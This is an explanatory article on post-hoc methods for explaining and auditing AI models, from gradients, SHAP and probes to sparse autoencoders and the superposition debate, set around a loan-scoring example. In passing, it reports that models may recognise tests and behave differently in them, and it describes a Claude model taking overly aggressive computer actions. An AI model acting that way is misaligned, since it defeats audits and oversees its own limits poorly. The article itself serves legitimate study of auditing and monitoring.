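# Sparse autoencoders for explaining and auditing AI models, compared with other post-hoc explanation methods

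## What an explanation of a model is for, and the questions an audit asks

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model produces its outputs. Explanations are needed because developers choose how a neural network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, and nobody writes down the rules the model ends up following.

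Researchers use several kinds of methods to try to recover some of those rules from a finished model. Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to one output. Probes are small classifiers that predict a chosen property from the model's internal state. Concept methods use examples of an idea to look for a direction in that state that represents it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the internal state as a short list of active "features", each of which then gets a label in words. Researchers began applying sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023.

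All of these explain a model post hoc, meaning after training and without changing how it works. The alternative is to design a model to be readable, for instance by forcing every prediction through a fixed set of human-named concepts. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that claims of readability by design also need testing. A bank that buys a general-purpose language model cannot choose a readable design and must explain the model it has.

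### Tokens, layers and activations

Suppose the bank passes each loan application, as text, to a language model that returns a score. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens and partly by transforming the list on its own. After the last layer, the model assigns a score to every token that could come next and uses these token scores to produce its answer.

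An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. In a large model, the list has thousands of entries. An application of 300 tokens that goes through 48 layers produces 14,400 activations. A sparse autoencoder usually takes one activation at a time. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes its input as the activation of a single token at a chosen layer. Researchers who study a decision often look at the last token before the answer, because information from the whole application has accumulated there.

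### Who can see inside, and who has to decide

With black-box access, an investigator can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, including its activations and its weights, the numbers set by training. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for partial access to the internals and "outside-the-box" for access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses "grey-box" for the access of a business that holds the logs, prompts and settings of a system it runs, but not the weights of the underlying model. Auditors who report grey-box access should specify which meaning they intend.

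According to the same paper, a model's owner typically has white-box access, a business running someone else's model has grey-box access, and an outside regulator has black-box access unless the owner cooperates. Probes, concept methods and sparse autoencoders all need the model's activations, so the parties with most reason to doubt an internal explanation often cannot reproduce it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should include at least black-box evidence, because the outputs come from the actual system and show how it behaves in practice. This evidence is limited because two models can give the same answers through very different computations, one of which may be a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar cases. Barez and colleagues add that a model may have learned to recognise tests and behave differently in them.

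Recipients differ in what they must decide as well as in what they can see:

- The developer decides what to repair and whether to release the model.
- An outside auditor decides whether the developer's claims hold, and with how much confidence.
- A regulator decides whether the system breaks a rule and whether to order a change.
- The business customer, here the bank, decides whether to put the model to work, on which applications and under what supervision.
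- The person affected, here an applicant with a refusal in hand, decides whether to accept it, correct an error in the file or contest it. Some jurisdictions give her a right to an explanation for this purpose.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds insurers and investors to the people who rely on audits of the most capable models. It proposes full reports for company boards, executives and in some cases regulators, with summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. Customers would therefore not see much of the evidence and would have to trust that someone else had tested it.

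### Faithfulness and plausibility

They would have to test faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg show how much the two can differ with an invented example, in which a system highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon do better at their task because the sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights were picked at random and don't show what mattered to the model.

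A reader's approval or a user's improved performance therefore doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when acting on it has legal consequences, as when a judge consults a prediction of reoffending. The danger is greatest with fluent text. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that prose explanations written by language models are more plausible than other types but aren't guaranteed to be faithful, and that they change with the wording of the request.

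Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers test the faithfulness of an explanation indirectly. For example, they delete the words that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also requires that a test be able to refute the explanation. Faithfulness is usually a matter of degree, and an explanation may be faithful enough for one task, or for one group of similar inputs, but not for others.

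### Six audit questions

An explanation can be faithful and still answer a question that the recipient did not ask. In the lending case an auditor might ask any of these:

- Single decision: why did this applicant get a refusal?
- Presence: does the model represent nationality?
- Use: does nationality change the score?
- Discovery: what unexpected concept is at work?
- Comparison: what changed between two versions of the model?
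- Absence: can we say that a behaviour is not there?

An explanation of a single decision applies only to that decision. If an applicant was refused because of her existing debts, knowing this is useful to her, but the regulator can't infer from it how nationality affects other applicants. Average results don't settle individual cases either, because a model can treat two nationalities alike on average and still give one applicant a worse score because of her nationality.

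The use question, unlike the presence question, has a simple black-box test. The auditor changes only the stated nationality in the application and compares the scores. The auditor must look inside the model to find out how nationality affects the score, or whether the model infers nationality from something else in the file.

### Why presence does not show use

Auditors are most likely to go wrong between presence and use, because a successful probe looks like a discovery about the model's reasoning. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows the gap in a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three whole numbers, i, j and k, and has three internal units:

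- unit 1 = i + j
- unit 2 = i + j + k
- unit 3 = k
- output = (0 × unit 1) + (1 × unit 2) + (0 × unit 3)

A probe reads k from unit 3 without error. But the output multiplies unit 3 by zero, so changing unit 3's value doesn't change the output. The output depends on k through unit 2 instead.

Early probing research mostly assumed that a model uses the properties a probe finds in its activations, according to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). A direct test is to remove a property from the activations and see whether the model's predictions change. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this for grammatical properties such as part of speech and found that high probe accuracy did not mean the model used the property.

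In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a finer version on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model with public weights. They instructed the model to answer wrongly when judging factual statements true or false, and used an existing probe to read truth from its activations. They then split the activations into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked the features twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6% and removing random ones flipped 1%. The preprint is a small study of one model and one main probe. When the team chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap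 narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, though the order stayed the same.

Probes can also miss information that affects a model's answer. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some activations changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. It also found later activations that no longer affected the answer, although a probe could read the count from them.

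*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports a mortgage experiment close to the bank's problem. The paper is a preliminary draft by two Bank of England staff writing in their own names. The experiment used 1,500 pairs of applications with the same credit score, income, loan size and other credit details within each pair. Only the names differed, with one more common among Black Americans and the other among White Americans. Gemma-3-12B, a later model in the same Google family, had to answer either approve or deny. Approval rates did not differ between the groups, and neither did the model's margin between the two answers. But inside the model, the average difference between paired activations grew from layer to layer, from zero to a distance of about 1,200 shortly before the final layer.

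Tripathy and Buckmann then multiplied that average difference by between 5 and 40 and added it to the activations. At sensitive middle layers, pushing the activations in one direction reversed nearly all the decisions, but pushing them in the other reversed few. In a second model, Qwen2.5, the opposite direction reversed more decisions.

The model represents a signal tied to race, but on ordinary applications the name made no measurable difference to the average outcome. The added push shows that the signal could change decisions if something amplified it. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that audits should test internals as well as outputs. That seems right for a model that will keep changing, but the pushes were many times larger than the natural difference, so the result is not evidence that the model was already discriminating.

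In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) showed that a model was actually using a representation of race in its decisions. Gemma 2B Instruct admitted 26% more White than Black applicants in a made-up university admissions task. They located a part of the activations that carried race and replaced its value with the average across races, which reduced the bias by 37 to 57%. Much of the bias remained, though, and changing the prompt's format could alter the representation of race.

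### Discovery, comparison and absence

A probe for nationality can detect only nationality. More generally, Feldhus and Kopf note that methods with a fixed list of concepts may miss other things a model has learned. In lending, the missed concept is often a proxy. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) measured how strongly a language model's internals represented race during financial tasks and found a sharp peak at the name of the applicant's university, such as Howard or Brigham Young. The researchers were already looking for that proxy, but the discovery question is about finding proxies that nobody suspects.

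Finding an unexpected concept in a model does not show whether it makes a behaviour more or less likely. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts a case from Anthropic's published assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, in which features labelled as security risks and unsafe code were active while the model took overly aggressive actions on a computer. Suppressing them made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had helped restrain it, so an auditor who relied on the labels would have weakened that restraint.

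Comparison is also difficult because an answer about one version of a model can't be assumed to hold after the developer changes it. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each conclusion to state the model version and conditions it applies to. Matching test scores don't show that nothing has changed, since the computation behind a behaviour can change while the measured behaviour stays the same.

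Absence is the hardest of the six questions to settle. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions, so even after 1,500 matched pairs, the next pair could give a different result. They think the model's internals can provide stronger evidence. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be good reason to think the model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics.

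The same reasoning would apply to nationality, but a failed search is weaker evidence of absence than it seems. In the counting models, some activations affected the answer even though probes could read little from them. Tripathy and Buckmann had already measured the size of the racial difference at every layer, but they could not trace it to particular features with a sparse autoencoder. If they had started with the autoencoder and stopped when it found no feature for race, they might have reported that the model did not represent race.

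## How attribution, probing and concept methods explain a model

Attribution methods are meant to explain a single decision, such as why a bank refused an applicant. Probes and concept methods analyze a model's activations on many inputs, either to look for a property or concept the auditor chooses or to search for such concepts.

### Scoring the input with gradients

Attribution extends a habit of people who work with linear models. If a lender's score is a weighted sum of income, debts and years in the job, each item contributes its weight times its value. A neural network has no fixed weight for income, but it does have a gradient, the rate at which the output changes when income changes very slightly. Baehrens and colleagues explained individual decisions with gradients in 2010, and later researchers multiplied the gradient by the input, a method that goes by the name "gradient times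 input":

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

F is the model's output and xᵢ is one of the numbers in its input. In a language model, each token is represented by a list of numbers, and researchers add up the scores of those numbers to get one score per token. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network produce all the scores.

The weakness of a gradient is that it describes the model only near the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable, which is easily adapted to lending. Suppose the bank's score rises from 0 to 1 as income rises from zero to £50,000, and stays at 1 above that. For an applicant who earns £100,000, a slightly different income would give the same score, so the gradient is zero and income gets no credit, even though her score would have been 0 with no income.

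Their remedy is integrated gradients. The auditor picks a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. The method collects the gradients along the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. With a baseline of zero income, the gradient in the example is 1/50,000 for the first half of the path and zero for the second half, so its average is 1/100,000. Multiplying this average by the £100,000 difference between the real income and the baseline gives a score of 1, which equals the amount income added to the output.

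In general, the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output on the real input and on the baseline. This property, called completeness, lets the auditor check the arithmetic. Software approximates the integral by averaging gradients at points along the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference. If the total is further off, the auditor should add points.

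The scores can expose faults that nobody was looking for. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. They found sensible trigger phrases, such as "how many" for numbers, but also found that the name "charles" pushed the network towards a yes/no answer. In a chemistry network, several atoms got identical scores despite having different neighbours, which led the team to a flaw in the network's design. In both cases, a person had to notice the odd scores and investigate.

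### How the baseline changes the scores

The completeness check catches numerical errors, but it can't show that the baseline was a good choice. For the applicant who earns £100,000, income scores 1 with a baseline of zero, 0.5 with a baseline of £25,000 and 0 with a baseline of £50,000. All three results pass the check, even though the model and the applicant are the same each time.

The formula also gives a score of zero to any item that equals its baseline value. If the bank uses its average customer as the baseline, an applicant with average debts gets zero for debts, however heavily the model weighs them. The choice of baseline therefore determines what the application is compared with. A developer may want to know how the application differs from a blank form, while a refused applicant probably wants to know how hers differs from one that the bank approved.

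Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that produces an output near zero and contains no signal of its own. The second condition is needed because a picture of a microscope could be altered slightly so that a network's score for "elephant" falls to zero, but attribution scores measured from that picture would partly reflect the microscope. A black image and an image of pure noise both avoid this problem, though they can produce different-looking explanations.

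For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses a baseline that replaces every token's embedding with zeros, an input that no real text produces. It argues that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so an all-zero embedding can stand for a word with no importance. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) still called the choice of baseline an open research question. Because that choice is unsettled, an explanation that omits its baseline is incomplete.

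The straight line is also a choice, since other paths from the baseline to the input give complete scores too. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight line always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims. They prove that integrated gradients is the only method within a defined class that satisfies certain other sets of requirements. Such a proof supports the method only for someone who accepts the requirements. Impossibility results also limit what attribution scores can establish about a model's behaviour.

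### LIME and SHAP: attribution from outputs alone

Computing gradients requires white-box access to the model. A bank that rents a model without that access can use LIME or SHAP instead, as long as the model returns a numerical score and the bank can query it many times.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. It approximates the model near one input with a simpler model that a person can read:

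1. Make many altered copies of the application, each with some words or fields removed or changed.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few terms, to the weighted scores.

LIME fits a simple model g by minimising the sum of π(z) × (F(z) − g(z))² over the altered copies z, plus a penalty for g's complexity. The weight π(z) falls as z gets further from the original. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

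They describe g, and describe the real model only as well as g imitates it. Sundararajan and colleagues like that the method doesn't depend on how the network is built, but point out that the altered copies may all fall where the model's output is flat. If every altered copy of the £100,000 application has an income between £90,000 and £110,000, they all score 1 and income gets a coefficient of zero. The auditor's choice of neighbourhood can therefore change the result as much as the choice of baseline does.

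SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from economics for dividing a joint cost or gain fairly among the participants. Lundberg and Lee applied it to the inputs of machine-learning models in 2016. Start with every item in the application at its baseline value, then switch the items to their real values one at a time, noting how the output changes at each switch. An item's score is its average change over all possible orders of switching:

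scoreᵢ = average over all orders of [v(items before i, and i) − v(items before i)]

Here v(S) is the model's output when the items in S have their real values and the others have their baseline values. As with integrated gradients, the scores sum to the difference between the real output and the baseline output.

The two methods can still divide the same total differently. Suppose the bank's score is the smaller of two ratings, one for income and one for collateral. An applicant has 1 for income and 3 for collateral, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives the whole score of 1 to income, because the income rating is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each rating 0.5, because whichever rating rises second appears to cause the increase. Sundararajan and colleagues, who published this example for two abstract variables, consider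 the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. More collateral would not have raised the applicant's score, but the equal split doesn't show this.

The computation needed for exact Shapley values also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten fields have 1,024 combinations of real and baseline values, which a computer can handle, but a 300-token application has far too many, so software estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Some combinations make no sense, such as an applicant with no income and a large mortgage. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that a network's outputs for inputs so unlike its training data could distort the scores.

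### Attribution inside a language model

Researchers also use attribution to score a model's components. The direct method is activation patching, in which they run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the applicant's name, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how the output changes. This shows that component's effect, but each component needs its own run.

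Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For each component, it multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output:

estimated effect = (patch activation − original activation) · gradient

This is gradient times input with a difference in place of the input, so it also relies on local gradients, which are often noisy in large networks. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique divides the output among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and so on back through the network. The shares are meant to add up to the same total at every layer, so the rules treat some changing quantities as fixed, including the attention weights, which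 set how much each token draws on earlier tokens.

The team compared relevance patching's estimates with the results of real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts. In each prompt, one person gives an object to another, and the two names are swapped between the prompts of a pair. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, attribution patching's estimates had almost no correlation with the real effects (0.006), while relevance patching's had a correlation of 0.956. The improvement was smaller for attention components.

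The method needs matched prompts, a one-token answer and rules chosen to suit the model's design. A loan model that answers "approve" or "deny" fits this format, but one that writes a letter to the applicant does not. Relevance propagation can also give different scores to two networks that produce identical outputs on every input, which violates a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues set for attribution. This is awkward for an explanation given to an applicant, since the scores could change while every decision stayed the same. It matters less to a developer who wants to find which components produced the output.

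In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used both gradients and relevance patching in a setting close to the bank's. They trained language models to make yes/no decisions from ten named fields according to a hidden rule, and computed a score for each field. When the models gave no explanation of themselves or a misleading one, gradient-based scores improved the accuracy of predictions about the models' further decisions by 3 to 5 percentage points. The gain is modest, but the experiment tests whether attribution helps someone predict a model, which a convincing heatmap can't show.

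### Probing: reading a chosen property from activations

An auditor who wants to know whether the model represents nationality can train a probe. She collects applications whose authors' nationality she knows, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually for one chosen token. She then fits a linear classifier to most of the examples and measures its accuracy on the rest:

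p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the activation, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. The probe yields an accuracy and a direction, w, along which the property becomes easier to read. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a simpler method, which averages the activations from many passages about cats and uses the direction from zero to that average as the direction for "cat".

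High accuracy shows that the layer's activations contain information about nationality, but not that the model uses it, because fitting and testing the probe don't involve the model's output. If a developer replaced every layer after the probed layer, the probe would still receive the same activations and have the same accuracy, even if the new layers ignored nationality.

The probe may also have learned a different property from the one it was trained to detect. If most applicants of one nationality in her examples live in the same city, a probe that detects the city will score well on nationality. More varied examples reduce this risk. A flexible probe can also learn the task itself from its training examples, and researchers use control tasks to check for this.

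A probe that reliably detects harmful answers can serve as a guardrail even if the model doesn't compute its answers from the signal the probe reads. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the AI company Anthropic uses probes as guardrails to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. Booth also describes work by the start-up Goodfire, which uses probes in training to reward models for how they reach an answer, as well as for getting it right. Goodfire has tried this only on models roughly 300 times smaller than the most advanced ones.

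### TCAV: from a concept vector to an effect on the output

Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, adds the model's output to what a probe measures. Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2018, mainly for image networks, where the standard illustration is whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras. In the lending case the concept might be "irregular income":

1. Collect passages that show the concept and a set of random passages without it.
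2. Record the activations of both sets at one layer and fit a linear classifier to separate them.
3. Take the direction that points towards the concept examples. This is the concept vector, v.
4. For each refused application, work out whether a tiny step along v would raise the model's score for refusal.

For an application x with activation a(x), step 4 computes

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where h is the part of the network that turns this activation into the refusal score, and ∇h is its gradient. The TCAV score is the share of applications for which S(x) is above zero. If 150 of 200 refused applications would move towards refusal, the score is 0.75.

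That number reflects only the direction of a concept's effect on each application, not its size, so a concept that barely affects 150 refusals gets the same 0.75 as one that largely determines them. A single score also needs a comparison, because a vector built from two random sets of passages can score high by chance. Finally, S(x) is a gradient, so it has the same flat-region problem as gradient times input. If a concept pushed an application well past the point of refusal, S(x) may be zero even though the concept contributed to the refusal.

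TCAV comes closer than a probe to showing whether the model uses a concept, because its score depends on the layers that produce the output. The score covers a class of inputs, so a regulator can learn more from it about how the model treats applicants in general than from one applicant's attribution. The auditor still has to think of the concept and find examples of it, and a poor set of examples gives a vector for something else.

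### Finding concepts without labels

ACE and CRAFT, both developed for images, don't require anyone to name concepts in advance. Ghorbani and colleagues introduced ACE (automatic concept-based explanations) in 2019. It cuts the images of one class into segments, groups segments with similar activations, and computes a TCAV score for each group. One group might contain pieces of wheel and another pieces of road. A person looks at each group and decides what, if anything, its segments have in common.

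CRAFT puts the activations of many image patches in a table and approximates that table as the product of two smaller ones with no negative entries. One lists concepts as directions in activation space, and the other gives the amount of each concept in each patch. CRAFT then varies these amounts and measures how much of the resulting variation in the model's output each concept accounts for. The auditor gets a ranked list of concepts, each illustrated by the patches that contain the most of it.

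The doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), which presents CRAFT, describes the change from attribution to concepts as a move from "where" to "what". A heatmap can show that a network relied on the middle of a picture without showing what it recognised there. Fel turned to concepts partly because attribution maps had done little to help people in complex tasks.

His thesis also shows that such methods have two phases. The first extracts concepts, which he treats as dictionary learning, where the method finds a set of directions that can be combined to reconstruct many activations. The second estimates how important each concept is by implicitly applying an attribution method to concepts instead of pixels. An auditor who distrusts a heatmap because it relies on a baseline or a local gradient therefore has the same reason to examine the importance scores in a concept explanation.

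### Recursive feature machines

Work on concept vectors for language models has focused on getting better directions from labelled examples. A team from MIT, the University of California San Diego and the University of Pennsylvania published a method for doing this in *Science* in February 2026. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the team looked for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, experts, personas and fondness for particular places. To find "conspiracy theorist", for example, they would compare the activations from 100 prompts about conspiracies with those from 100 unrelated prompts.

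The tool that compares them is a recursive feature machine. It fits a flexible predictor f of the concept label from the activation, then finds the directions to which f is most sensitive. To do so, it averages over the training examples the matrix formed from the gradient of f:

M = average of ∇f(a) ∇f(a)ᵀ

It uses M to give those directions more weight, refits the predictor and repeats. The concept vector is the leading direction of the final M, along which the predictions change most.

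This gradient is computed from the predictor f and does not involve the language model's output, so up to this point the method is a more elaborate probe. To test the effect on outputs, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations at many layers, then check whether its answers take on the concept. MIT News describes a model that, after the team strengthened the "conspiracy theorist" concept, explained the origins of a famous photograph of Earth as a conspiracy theorist would.

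The vectors can also be used to monitor models. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), the preprint of this work, reports that predictors built on concept representations detected hallucinations and toxic content more accurately than models that evaluated the outputs directly.

How well steering works depends heavily on which token's activation researchers use to build the vector. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, repeated the test on the same 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with public weights. They kept the recursive feature machine and changed only the token, choosing among four formatting tokens at the end of each prompt. Steering succeeded for about 10% of the fears with the original token and 74.5% with another. For moods, it succeeded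 for 99% with the original token and 72.5% with the other token.

Davarmanesh and colleagues then chose the token separately at each layer. Each concept prompt began with an instruction, such as one to personify someone afraid of marriage, and they picked the token with the highest attention to that instruction. Overall success rose from 49.3% to 78.2%. It reached about 95% when they also replaced the yes/no concept labels with graded ones and steered only the layers where attention to the instruction was significantly high.

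These results matter for the absence question because an auditor using the original setting would have failed to steer about half the concepts, and most of those failures came from the procedure. Successful steering also needs careful interpretation. The prompts told the model to play a part, so a vector built from them may capture the model's response to that instruction. As in the mortgage experiment, adding the vector shows only that its direction can change an answer.

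### What the auditor must supply, and what comes back

An auditor who specifies less in advance has to interpret more afterwards. A probe returns an answer about a property she named, while CRAFT returns patches that she must name herself. A single run of any of these methods cannot show how two versions of a model differ or that a behaviour is absent. She can compare versions by applying the same method with the same settings to both. To establish that a behaviour is absent, she has to show that the method would have found it with her settings if it were there.

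| Method | What the auditor specifies beforehand | Access needed | What comes out | Audit question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | One input and the output to explain | White-box | A score per token or field | Single decision |
| Integrated gradients | The same, plus a baseline | White-box | Scores that sum to the change from the baseline output | Single decision |
| LIME | One input, how to alter it, and how close the copies must be | Black-box, with many queries | Coefficients of a simple local model | Single decision |
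| SHAP | One input and baseline values for its parts | Black-box, with many queries | Scores that sum to the change from the baseline output | Single decision |
| Relevance patching | Matched prompts, a measure of the output, and propagation rules | White-box | An estimated effect for each internal component | Single decision; use, for the property that differs between the prompts |
| Linear probe | A property, labelled examples and a layer | White-box | An accuracy and a direction | Presence |
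| TCAV | Concept examples, a class of inputs and a layer | White-box | The share of inputs whose output rises along the concept vector | Use |
| ACE and CRAFT | A class of inputs and a layer, but no concept | White-box | Groups of examples without names, ranked by importance | Discovery |
| Recursive feature machine | A concept, prompts with and without it, tokens and layers | White-box | A concept vector for monitoring or steering | Presence; with steering, whether the concept can change the output |
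| Sparse autoencoder | A layer and a dictionary trained on it, but no concept | White-box | A short list of active features with labels | Discovery |

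## How a sparse autoencoder explains a model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents an activation with a few active features from a dictionary that has many more entries than the activation has numbers. For an activation of 4,000 numbers, the dictionary might have 16,000 entries or a million, with perhaps 50 active at once.

The dictionary is this large because models may store more concepts than they have numbers to store them in, a hypothesis known as superposition.

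### Superposition

If two concepts have directions at right angles, the strength of one doesn't affect the reading of the other. But a list of n numbers has room for only n such directions. Many more fit if the directions can overlap a little. The introductory post *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the number as roughly e^(Cn), where C depends on how much overlap is allowed. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others that overlap with it look slightly active too.

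Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested when a network will accept this price. They invented data with n features, trained a small network to squeeze each example into fewer than n numbers, and had it recover the features:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In the simplest case, a network stores two features, x₁ and x₂, in one number, h = x₁ − x₂, and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, both come back correctly. If both are 1, then h is 0 and the network loses both. But if each feature is active on one token in a hundred, independently of the other, both are active on only one token in 10,000.

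The trained networks behaved accordingly. When a network had only two numbers to store five features, it kept the two most important features and dropped the rest if all five were usually active. If the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, though they interfered with each other somewhat. The same network without the ReLU never stored more than two. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

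### The dispute over readable neurons

A language model's neurons are the units in the MLP, the part of a layer that transforms each token's list of numbers separately. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Superposition became the leading explanation for this. Superposition would make neurons polysemantic, but *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can also be polysemantic without it. A model could store no more features than it has neurons and still place them along directions that don't line up with the neurons.

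In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped propose the superposition explanation, rejected it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. He also re-examined the circuit that first illustrated superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He found that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination of neurons.

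Cammarata blames most of InceptionV1's apparent disorder on its architecture and weak tools. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. For neurons that still respond to a mixture of things, he proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect related things during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

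From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. If that is right, auditors could study neurons directly and might not need an SAE.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to the Hindustan Times, he also worries that researchers can understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it, and that a harmless-looking neuron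 could matter in combination with others. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

Nanda's point about definitions matters a great deal when comparing the numbers. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and he now puts the share with one main meaning at about 70%, based on a random sample of 500. Sampling error, at about four percentage points, can't account for the gap. But the 2023 test was much stricter than having one main meaning. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that it counted only neurons for which a short, machine-written explanation captured over half the variance in activation. The blog thezvi also warns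 against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

A loose definition would be risky in lending. Suppose a neuron responds to both foreign names and irregular income. Someone might call it a single detector of "unusual applicants", but a regulator would need to know which of the two affected the score.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer evidence. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those sub-networks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that affected the model far more than their others, though the team acknowledges that some are genuinely polysemantic.

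*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same loss limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The paper also notes that Goodfire left one always-active sub-network untouched. With that included, the Goodfire model kept about 18% of its active neurons. The study is pseudonymous and nobody has reviewed it, but it identifies a practical problem. Even if every neuron were readable, a complete explanation of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would have hundreds of thousands of entries.

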